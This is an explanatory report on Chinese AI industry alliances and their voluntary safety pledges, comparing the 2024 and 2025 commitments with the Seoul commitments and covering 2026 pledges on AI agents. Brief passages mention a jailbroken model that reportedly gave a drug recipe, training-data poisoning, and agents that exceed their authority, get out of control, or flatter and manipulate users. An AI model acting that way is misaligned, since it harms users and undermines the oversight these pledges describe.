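# AI safety alliances and the sharing of safety practice among Chinese AI developers

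## China's AI industry alliances and how their safety programmes work

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a Chinese membership body of companies, universities, research institutes and government units. It was founded in October 2017, a few months after the government issued a national AI plan. Its work is still mostly promoting the industry, but in recent years it has also become the main place where rival Chinese developers cooperate on safety. In December 2024, seventeen developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which include promises to set up safety teams and test their models.

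A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), serves as AIIA's secretariat. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT staff organise the pledge, test models and help write standards. Companies take part voluntarily, but they make their promises to an arm of the ministry that promotes and helps regulate their industry.

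### What an industry alliance is

*China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes industry alliances (产业联盟) as platforms the Chinese state uses to coordinate local governments, universities and companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, included the idea in its July 2017 AI plan, and central, provincial and city governments then set up their own alliances. A state-affiliated research centre counted 83 alliances in the AI sector in 2017 and 190 in 2019.

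According to Luong and Arnold, a government sponsor usually establishes a Chinese AI industry alliance, supports it financially and supervises its decisions. A trade association founded by firms alone, by contrast, takes its money and agenda from those firms and argues their case to government. Membership in a Chinese alliance can also make companies eligible for public money. Hangzhou restricts certain research subsidies to companies that take part in the city's technology alliance, and Wuhan reserves some of its AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance participation. Some alliances help the Communist Party place officials and committees inside private member companies. Chinese planners studied American, European and Japanese alliances before building their own, but the degree of state direction is peculiar to China.

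Twenty-two firms founded an AI alliance in Shanghai after the city government called for one in a policy document. They did so under the guidance of the city's economy and informatisation commission, according to *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟* by Shanghai SASAC, the municipal regulator of state-owned companies. The lead founder was INESA, a state-owned electronics group, and the others included Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, a Shanghai arm of Microsoft's research laboratory and the engineering group ABB. INESA's chairman, who also chaired the alliance, told the first council meeting to put enterprises first, with guidance from government and support from society, according to Shanghai SASAC's *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立* (2019).

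### AIIA and its secretariat

AIIA repeats this pattern at national level, though accounts differ on who founded it. Luong and Arnold say a group of institutions did, led by four central bodies: MIIT, the science ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. New America's *Translation* (2019), which relies on AIIA's website, describes CAICT as the group's leader. The two accounts are probably compatible, since CAICT answers to MIIT and Luong and Arnold also list it among the founding institutions.

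Luong and Arnold provide the best public count of AIIA's membership, but it relies on a list from March 2020. That list had 567 members, although the alliance claimed 630. They included 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. There were 28 vice-chairs, 189 board members and 350 ordinary members. State-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, 19 percent of the board seats and 9 percent of the ordinary memberships. The large private firms Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were also vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold infer that AIIA's activities follow central government priorities, perhaps more than the wishes of industry where the two differ. That is a reasonable inference from who holds the seats, though they did not observe the leadership overruling private members.

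The alliance of that period held conferences, trained staff and picked promising start-ups for support, but safety was not what brought its members together. iDeepWise won its medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. Of the 158 members that worked only on AI, about 2 percent were building general-purpose tools. The rest sold products and services such as business software, data services, service robots and face recognition.

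AIIA has since more than doubled in size. At its February 2026 plenary meeting, it reported 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. In 2025, AIIA published 58 technical specifications and created a Strategic Committee chaired by Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT. The MIIT official who addressed the meeting described manufacturing as the main arena for AI and included stronger industry self-regulation in the last of his four priorities. Still, three of the six research products that AIIA released that day dealt with safety, security or the governance of algorithms, including a new version of the AI Safety Benchmark, its shared programme of model tests.

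A few of the alliance's many groups do its safety work. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, Elmgren and Guest (2024) point to the Safety Governance Committee and to working groups on science and technology ethics and on policy and law. CAICT co-organises all of them. The policy group convened companies and scholars to discuss a draft AI law, written by Chinese law professors, that would make safety assessments compulsory for "critical AI". CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, used the safety committee to collect examples of good practice in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting model weights and reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2023 AIIA also announced a "Deep Alignment" project to produce a guide to aligning models with human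 values, but a year later Elmgren and Guest could find no output from it.

CAICT brings its own influence to the alliance. Its experts publish articles setting out MIIT's position on current questions and contribute to legislation. It has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018, and by March 2024 it had assessed more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, mostly for capability and usefulness. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies submit to these evaluations largely because a good score helps sell their products. This gives companies a reason to take part in the safety programme apart from conscience or the law.

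The same few people run several of these bodies. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. The World Internet Conference (2025) lists Wei Kai as director of CAICT's AI research institute. According to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), he also heads AIIA's General Group and is secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, the ministry's committee for AI standards. A developer that signs a pledge, enters a test and comments on a draft standard may therefore be dealing with the same office at every stage. This makes it easy to carry a practice from one stage to the next, but it also leaves the programme without an examiner independent of its organiser.

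### The draft pledge of 2019

On 31 May 2019, AIIA released its first attempt at a common pledge for its members, the draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, and invited comments until 30 June. The draft has eighteen short articles in New America's translation, most of them general principles such as fairness, privacy and human well-being.

Article 5 comes closest to the present idea of AI safety. Signatories would evaluate the risks of their systems, make them harder to tamper with and ensure that humans could supervise a system and promptly take it over. Under other articles, which anticipated parts of the later programme, members would carry out ethical reviews, help to write standards, build the capacity to assess whether systems met them, and share their experience of governance. But the drafters included no deadlines, tests, reporting requirements or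 penalties, so a company could have signed without making any change that an outsider could check. They also reserved the interpretation of the text to AIIA.

Other Chinese bodies were also publishing AI principles at the time. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several universities and institutes and an AI industry league had issued the Beijing AI Principles, as reported in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). On 17 June, while AIIA's comment period was still open, a national expert committee published principles for the whole country, as Zhang (2019) reported for China Daily in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*. In the version China Daily printed, these principles already called on developers to show self-discipline and make their systems more controllable.

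It is unclear whether the pledge was ever finalised. New America's translators could not tell whether all AIIA members would sign a final version, and AIIA does not appear to have published one, or a list of signatories. Five years later, Elmgren and Guest wrote that the alliance had "drafted" a pledge and that companies had agreed to help formulate standards for its principles. But the only source they cite for the pledge is a translation of the draft, and Article 11 of the draft already contains that promise on standards, so their account does not show that any company signed. The pledge may well have lapsed, but CSET's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a 2021 CAICT text, covers the same themes as Articles 5 to 9 of the draft. If CAICT took those themes from the draft, it turned a pledge meant for companies into its own research agenda. AIIA did not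 have a safety pledge signed by named companies until more than three years after the CAICT text.

### Other bodies in the field

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Tsinghua University as its centre, alongside CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an industrial research centre under MIIT. Its founders came from a group of scientists and former officials who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and wanted to join the international discussion after Britain and the United States set up institutes in 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister,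 wrote that it had government support, but it was not clear which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the planning commission. The head of one of the commission's centres spoke at CnAISDA's meeting in July 2025, which is consistent with that suggestion but does not confirm it. In mid-2025 the network seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models, although several of its members did. It has no evident power to require anything of a company. Its role in the safety pledge has been to lend its name to an expanded version, the Commitments Framework of July 2025, which CAICT again led.

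The Internet Society of China is a national association of internet companies and related institutions under MIIT's supervision. It can ask its members to follow common rules, but it cannot license or ban a model. In AI safety, it has mainly brought other organisations together. In 2024 it helped launch the West Bund Dialogue with universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Shanghai district government, and research arms of Alibaba and Tencent joined as co-sponsors. The founding text, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *西岸对话*, contains plans for regular meetings and a channel for participants to review one another's cases, standards and policy tools, but it does not require them to submit any.

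TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee of China's official standards body, writes technical documents, including a voluntary framework for AI risks and a set of requirements for generative AI services. TC260 cannot punish developers, so its documents bind them in practice only when a regulator uses the documents to judge whether a company has complied with the law. This makes TC260's standards closer to mandatory than AIIA's work.

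The CAC manages a rough counterpart to AIIA, the China Cyberspace Security Association, which has a working group on safety evaluations under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Elmgren and Guest list Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba's cloud business and SenseTime among its members, so large developers can belong to parallel safety groups attached to different regulators.

### What the law already requires

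Chinese developers had legal duties on safety well before AIIA's 2024 pledge, and some of the actions they report as voluntary overlap with those duties. Singer and colleagues trace three sets of rules. The first, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms. The second, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, audio and other media) and introduced conspicuous labels for it. The third, the 2023 Interim Measures, governs generative AI services and requires providers to carry out assessments that in practice focus on politically sensitive output.

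The first of these requires algorithm filing. A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must enter the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment in a CAC registry within ten working days of launch. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, providers of generative AI with the same potential influence must also complete a security assessment. Regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service. AIIA's pledge carries no comparable consequence. At most, the alliance can plausibly withhold things that a company values, such as a published score or a place in a drafting group.

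The law has a gap that affects the most capable models. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt research and development that a company has not opened to that public. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without triggering the assessment. Voluntary commitments could add the most here by addressing frontier risk, the risk that a model causes severe harm, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or that humans lose control of it. But a signatory that reports screening a chatbot for prohibited content before release may only be describing what the law already requires.

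The boundary between alliance work and government rules is still shifting. In 2019 AIIA proposed ethics review as one of several self-discipline practices. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that by April 2026 MIIT and nine other departments had released a pilot guideline on ethics review for AI.

### The two meanings of *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It can describe a model that does not harm its users, a server that resists intruders or a country whose political order is stable. Official translators have to choose which meaning to convey. In the Commitments Framework, which IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces in both languages, they translated the *anquan* testing of models as "security and safety testing" in the heading of the second commitment, but translated *anquan* as just "safety" a few lines later.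 For infrastructure, they used "security".

A company could keep the Chinese version of the promise to test for safety by testing for illegal or politically prohibited output, a field known as content safety (内容安全), or by running checks against hacking. Readers of the English version may instead expect tests for dangerous capabilities. AIIA's own benchmark mixes these subjects. Its 2024 categories included leaks of personal data, politically sensitive content and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. "Controllable", which often appears next to *anquan* in Chinese documents, is similarly ambiguous. Elmgren and Guest note that policymakers often seem to mean the state's sovereign control over the technology, whereas safety researchers mean human control over a particular system. A pledge is therefore informative only if the text names the risk or the company describes the test.

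### The five steps of a programme

A complete safety programme of this kind has five steps. The table gives the division of labour.

| Step | What the company does | Who organises it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Signs a common list of commitments | AIIA, with CAICT as secretariat; CnAISDA for the 2025 version |
| Disclosure | Describes its safety measures and the limits of its models | CAICT, with the signatories |
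| Testing | Enters a model in shared tests | CAICT, with AIIA's Safety Governance Committee |
| Standards | Helps to draft common requirements and then applies them | AIIA and MIIT/TC1 for industry documents, TC260 for cybersecurity standards |
| Incident exchange | Passes on flaws and failures that could affect others | The Commitments Framework names no organiser |

The order of the steps is more logical than chronological. CAICT and AIIA ran the first round of the AI Safety Benchmark in early 2024, months before any company signed the pledge. When CAICT presented the Commitments Framework in July 2025, it announced disclosure and testing as the next ways to put the promises into practice, IT之家 reported. Each step is also more demanding for a company than signing the pledge. Disclosure lets competitors compare its practices with their own, testing can produce a bad score, and a regulator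 may end up using a standard to judge it.

The pledge provides the least support for exchanging information about incidents. Signatories of the Commitments Framework promise to set up emergency procedures for their own infrastructure, assign responsibility and make improvements after an incident. Under a commitment on international cooperation, they also promise to share experience and best practice in identifying and controlling risks. Neither clause requires a company to tell its competitors or AIIA about an incident.

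## Writing a safety pledge that rival firms will sign

The pledge that seventeen companies signed in December 2024 has a preamble and six commitments, each a few sentences long. In the preamble, the companies adopt the text as a code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance contains no reporting duty, complaints procedure, deadline or rule for expelling a company that breaks the pledge. An outsider who suspects a breach can only compare the wording with what the company makes public.

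### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, a signatory appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team to assess risks, and manages those risks from a model's development through its deployment. It also defines "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases a model as open source. The company itself decides what is realistic. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces the Chinese wording, which is looser still because it refers to baselines that fit "actual needs" (实际需求). Signatories do not have to publish the leader's name, the size of the team or the baselines. A former employee could reveal that a company had no safety team, but a customer could hardly tell from the product. Open-source releases are a little easier to check because anyone can download an open-weight model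 and try to get past its safeguards. The tester would still have to show that the safeguards were not "appropriate", a word AIIA does not define.

In Commitment II, companies promise to have experts red-team a model before they release or update it. No other promise in the pledge has so clear a deadline, and a company that launched an untested model would plainly be breaking this one. But signatories do not have to publish their results or even announce that they ran the tests, and the pledge sets no minimum score for release. Harmful output from a model is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its promise. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, mentions an earlier DeepSeek model that was easy to jailbreak (prompt into ignoring its safeguards) and that reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. A signatory could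 test such a model and release it anyway without breaking the pledge.

Commitment II's testing priorities are also a problem. For large models, signatories give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital needs to know whether a model's answers are reliable, but these tests do not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. A company could therefore keep the commitment without ever testing for frontier risk.

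In Commitment III, companies promise to protect their training data against poisoning (the deliberate insertion of corrupted examples), encrypt customer data, restrict access to it and stop their models from revealing it. Outsiders sometimes discover failures, such as user records on an open server or a chatbot that recites a document another customer uploaded. Such a leak shows that the company failed to protect its data, but the company may still have had the policies and technical measures it promised. Poisoning is much harder to see from outside, because the model may behave normally most of the time and only the developer can inspect the full training data.

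Signatories make similar promises about their hardware and software in Commitment IV. They pledge to monitor the systems that run their models, conduct regular penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems), report the weaknesses they find and prepare an incident response. They do not say how often they will test or who will receive the reports. An outsider might notice an outage or a theft, but could not tell whether a signatory had run a penetration test the month before.

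Commitment V, on transparency, is the easiest promise to check. Signatories agree to disclose their safety measures and describe what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, so anyone could see if a company released a model with no such description. But the standard is low. A company can tell the public about risks through model documentation, a service agreement or some other means, so a general warning in the terms of use might be enough.

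In Commitment VI, which covers research, companies promise to assess the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI (AI that operates robots and other machines). They also promise to share the findings openly and to build systems that help with society's most pressing problems. The pledge does not specify how much research companies must do or by when, though a signatory that published no safety research for several years would look bad. The mention of uncontrollable elements is the closest that the December text comes to loss of human control, and the drafters removed it seven months later.

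### Who signed and who did not

The first seventeen signatories included the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Four were younger model developers (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), and four were older AI companies (SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm). The other three were the security company 360, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, which is also state-owned.

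Some of these are hard to recognise in the English list, which uses literal translations of the companies' legal names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, signed only through its subsidiary Volcano Engine, and the pledge has no clause on whether a subsidiary's signature covers the rest of its group. A critic of Doubao would have to show that it does before accusing ByteDance of breaking its promise.

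By July 2025 five more companies had joined, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which relies on a website that CAICT and AIIA had just launched. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. These firms matter because they build AI into devices and networks, but none is known mainly for developing the most capable models.

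Several companies known for their models are not among the 22. The most prominent is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In January 2025 Singer named it with DeepSeek as a Chinese start-up whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun is also absent, although its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025, a statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour. That statement was more demanding than AIIA's pledge, so StepFun probably didn't stay out because it was unwilling to be associated with safety. Xiaomi and Meituan, which train their own large models, are missing too, though each has since joined a pledge on AI agents.

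It is unclear whether AIIA invited these companies and, if it did, why they declined. Concordia AI's count dates from July 2025, and others may have signed since. Still, the pledge had been open for more than seven months by that July, and at least two of China's leading start-ups had not joined.

### The comparison with Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul. The governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Singer found that the Chinese pledge strongly resembled this text, sometimes with identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired it directly. Both groups of companies promise red-teaming, internal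 safety structures, information about what their models can do, and more research.

Singer somewhat overstates the similarity between the two pledges when he writes that both groups promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. Only the Seoul signatories say they will look for "severe and novel threats". The table shows where the two texts differ most.

| Subject | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
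|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company sets "realistic" baselines and need not publish them | Company sets thresholds for intolerable severe risk, explains them and gives examples |
| Model exceeds the threshold | No stated consequence | Company follows a process set in advance and, in the extreme, does not develop or deploy the model |
| Publication | Company discloses safety measures and model limits, with no date | Company publishes a safety framework before the next summit |
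| Outside testing | No mention | Company uses external red-teaming and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Model weights | No specific mention | Company invests in protecting unreleased weights |
| Open-source releases | Company takes "appropriate" safety measures | No mention |
| Training and customer data | Company guards against poisoning, encrypts data and controls access | No mention |

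The main difference is that a Seoul threshold connects a measurement to a decision. A developer first describes a level of risk it would consider intolerable, such as a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. It then tests how close its model is to that level and applies safeguards. It has promised not to develop or deploy the model unless it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. AIIA's signatories also set baselines, but they do not say what they will do when a model falls short of one, and they never promise to withhold a model.

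Seoul signatories also kept considerable freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments and others they trust, and a company could set one so high that no model would reach it for years. They can withhold sensitive commercial information. They promise to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing their models, so a company can answer that none do. A signatory that ignores the whole text faces no penalty.

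Even so, the Seoul commitments are easier to enforce through public criticism. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone could check whether it had. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) could therefore describe compliance as patchy. Critics can also argue that a published threshold is too high or compare it with later test results, but they cannot do either with an AIIA baseline that stays inside the company.

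The Chinese text is more thorough on some subjects. Singer points to its fuller promises on data and infrastructure and to its line on open-source releases, an area where Chinese developers are especially competitive. He suggests that the drafters avoided red lines because the government wanted to show support for AI after a crackdown on technology companies had damaged confidence. This is plausible, but he cites no drafter who gave that reason. AIIA's signatories, unlike Seoul's, do not promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, but this gap probably matters little because Chinese law already required conspicuous labels on synthetic media.

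Only three Chinese companies signed both texts. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original Seoul list, although the organisers had approached others before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI (MLex, 2025). Singer had hoped that the December pledge would prepare more Chinese firms to sign the international one. He noted that China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that Britain sponsored in 2023. The two additions fit his hope to a small degree, but Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent had signed only the December pledge, which has no thresholds.

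### What changed in July 2025

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented the Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an industry ministry research centre. The first five commitments stayed the same in substance, but the drafters rewrote the sixth and added a seventh.

In the new sixth commitment, companies promise to prevent frontier risks as well as research them, to assess more carefully how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI considers this a slightly stronger focus on frontier safety, but notes that the new text does not define the risks and drops the references to agents and embodied AI. The December text also covered "uncontrollable elements" in such systems, whereas the new sentences cover misuse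 (滥用) by people. A model that escaped its developer's control without anyone misusing it would therefore fit the old wording better.

The pledge seems to omit specific risks deliberately, or at least not out of ignorance. At the same event, Yu, the head of the institute that led the drafting, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, according to Concordia AI. If the pledge had named these dangers, an outsider could have asked each company whether it tested for them.

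The seventh commitment covers international discussions on AI safety and the exchange of experience. Companies also promise public education and skills training, partly to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI. Outsiders can see whether a company attends international meetings, but attending is easy, and the pledge does not require signatories to share anything in particular there.

Differences between the Chinese and English versions suggest that foreign readers were an important audience. In the Chinese preamble, the signatories say that commitments to self-discipline are key to winning the trust of society (社会信任). The official English version has "the international community" instead of "society". The new name and CnAISDA's sponsorship were also aimed at foreign readers.

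### The dispute over DeepSeek

The change of sponsor led to an argument about who had signed. AI Frontiers wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had signed in December 2024 and refused seven months later, that would suggest China's best-known model developer was backing away from its promises just as the government was becoming more interested in it.

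A reader of the article objected that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so naturally companies had not signed it yet. According to the reader, DeepSeek had just reported on how it had carried out the original pledge.

The objection is a poor description of the July text. The Framework is written as a pledge, with a preamble and seven commitments, and the plan for future work appears only in the accompanying announcement. But the objection is probably right on the main point. CnAISDA's members launched the Framework, and they are universities and research institutes, not AI companies. The announcement did not list any companies that had accepted the new text. It mentioned "signatory companies" that CAICT would work with, but that phrase could refer to the companies that had already signed in December.

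The five newcomers probably signed the December version, and companies may never have had a separate opportunity to sign the July one. Concordia AI's description of the CAICT website also supports this reading. The site showed the newcomers joining the original seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, and it grouped examples of company practice under six commitments, although the Framework has seven.

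AI Frontiers may have known of a list that it did not print. Without such a list, the safest conclusion is that DeepSeek remains bound by the original six commitments. There is no public sign that it accepted the revised sixth or the new seventh. The same is true of Alibaba, Tencent and the other signatories, so DeepSeek does not appear unusual.

### Two pledges on AI agents

Two separate pledges in 2026 addressed AI agents, which the drafters had removed from the Framework. An agent can plan and carry out a task of several steps, such as comparing flights and buying a ticket, with little supervision. It therefore needs access to a user's accounts and personal data, and its mistakes can have direct consequences.

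The Internet Society of China released the first of these pledges in Beijing on 13 July 2026. It covers how agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports 31 first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine. Meituan and the app company Lianshang also signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). CAICT was involved in this pledge too, although another association was in charge. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained that the pledge mainly requires companies to control risks at every stage, from collecting data to storing and processing it.

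Published accounts summarise the pact without reproducing it, and they mention no deadline, auditor, complaints procedure or penalty. The full text could contain one of these, but an enforcement clause would have been the most newsworthy part, so its absence from the reports is some evidence that there is none. Lianshang's chief executive promised that his company would follow the pact closely and build a system to protect personal information throughout an agent's life, but he did not say how anyone outside the company could confirm this.

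CAICT led the second pledge, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which twenty founding organisations released at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. A federation of Chinese internet associations organised the drafting. CAICT presented the convention as a way to carry out the call for industry self-discipline in government guidelines on agents from earlier that year. The CAC, MIIT and the economic planning commission issued those guidelines, according to Global Times' *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The authorities listed 19 uses for agents to encourage, and called for the technology to be safe and controllable.

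快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names CAICT and seventeen companies:

- the internet and technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Douyin, Huawei and Tencent;
- the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi;
- the security companies 360, Qi An-Xin and Sangfor;
- the financial technology company Du Xiaoman, the software company AsiaInfo, China Mobile's internet subsidiary, Chang'an Communication and the marketing technology company Shenyan.

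Volcano Engine was also a founder, according to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*, which leaves one of the 20 organisations unnamed. Ten of these eighteen companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are not named, and at most one of them could be the missing founder. The group is mainly companies that own the phones, apps and payment systems an agent would act through, and most of the start-ups that specialise in models are absent.

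This membership helps to explain the contents. The convention has eight measures:

1. Build systems through which agents can establish trust.
2. Build the infrastructure to connect agents.
3. Make agents from different companies work together.
4. Strengthen security.
5. Improve governance.
6. Protect users' rights.
7. Speed up the use of agents across industries.
8. Share the technology widely.

The fourth, fifth and sixth measures are mainly about safety. Most of the others are about market growth, and a phone maker whose agent must operate inside another company's app has a strong commercial interest in the third.

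The safety measures are more concrete than most of the AI Safety Commitments. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the founders promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. These measures are meant to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control, whether through a technical flaw or an attack. Users are to keep the right to know what an agent does, to choose, and to make the final decision on important matters. The founders also promise to guard against agents that flatter or manipulate people, and to give extra protection to children and the elderly.

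An outsider could check some of this by using the product. If an agent transferred a large sum without asking, its maker would struggle to argue that the user had kept the final decision. A circuit breaker is harder to verify, because the founders have not said publicly what abnormal behaviour triggers it or how quickly it must work.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that the founders will take the lead in carrying out the convention and submit to oversight by industry associations and the public. The December 2024 pledge similarly promised stakeholder oversight. No account of the convention describes a penalty. IT之家 reports that the founders will develop technology for testing whether an agent complies with rules, but does not say that anyone must pass such a test.

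### Broad wording or binding wording

Anyone drafting a voluntary pledge has to decide how much precision the signatories will tolerate. AIIA chose wording that a telecommunications operator, a phone maker and a developer of frontier models could all accept. A good argument for this is that once a company has signed, CAICT can ask it to describe its practices or enter a test, and can point to its signature if it hesitates. A strict text with two signatories would give CAICT little influence over the rest of the industry. But the broad wording also lets companies with almost no safety programme make the same promise and claim the same credit as companies with serious ones.

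A pledge on online marketing from October 2026 shows that Chinese companies do sign more precise texts. Beijing's market regulator organised it, and eight companies signed, including Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and 360. According to IT之家's *北京组织百度、巨量引擎、腾讯、快手、京东集团、美团、360、凤凰网签署《互联网营销宣传自律公约》*, they promise to verify advertisers' identities and licences, keep the electronic records for at least three years, label advertisements made with deep synthesis and give investigators data. An inspector could check the record-keeping promise by asking for a two-year-old record.

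The difference in signatories, eight for the marketing pledge and 31 for the Internet Society of China's pact, does not show that precision drives companies away. A city regulator selected the eight, while a national association invited companies from across the country. The marketing pledge also draws on existing laws on advertising, online commerce and consumer protection, so the companies were partly agreeing to duties they already had. Drafters of an AI safety pledge have less to build on, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks.

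The Seoul commitments avoid part of this difficulty by specifying procedure and leaving the content to each company. A company must set a threshold, publish it and say what happens if a model exceeds it, but it chooses where the threshold lies. Twenty companies had accepted these terms by February 2025, including most of the leading Western developers. AIIA could change its pledge in a similar way without settling any scientific question. Signatories could publish the name of their safety leader, state their risk baselines and report by a fixed date on the tests they ran before each major release. They would not have to reveal how they train their models, and anyone could see if a report was missing.

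Chinese companies may have their own reason to resist precise promises. Singer argues that AIIA's work has often foreshadowed regulation, and he traces parts of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations its working groups made in 2019 and 2020. A company that expects this to happen again has to consider that any precise promise could become a legal duty, even if the pledge carries no penalty, so vague wording is safer. But a company might also sign because it hopes to influence the rules that follow.

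CAICT has obtained companies' signatures first and looked for detail afterwards. In March 2025, three months after the first seventeen signed, it began collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments.

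## Publishing what the signatories do

CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025 to describe what they were doing. It asked how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT also encouraged them to explain how they evaluate risks, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are the kind of safety framework that the Seoul signatories promised to publish. CAICT wanted to compile the answers into best practices for the industry.

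The companies had not promised this much detail when they signed. Evaluation datasets are especially sensitive because a rival that obtains one can train its model to pass the test.

### What eighteen companies disclosed

Eighteen companies responded, and in July 2025 CAICT and AIIA opened a public website with the results. In its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT (2026) counts 43 practices on the site, which fall under the pledge's six commitments. Its list of the topics covered includes the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, but not evaluation datasets or test results.

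CAICT counted 22 signatories in the same report, so at least four disclosed nothing. The report does not name them, and some may have joined too late to answer.

The site has fewer than the 108 entries it would have if each of the eighteen companies had described one practice under each of the six commitments. CAICT must have merged similar answers, selected among them, or received nothing from many companies on some subjects. Merging probably explains much of the difference, since Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices. It found them "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into what individual companies do. Concordia AI is not a hostile critic, since it has worked with AIIA's safety committee and saw the website as a sign that CAICT was still actively promoting the pledge.

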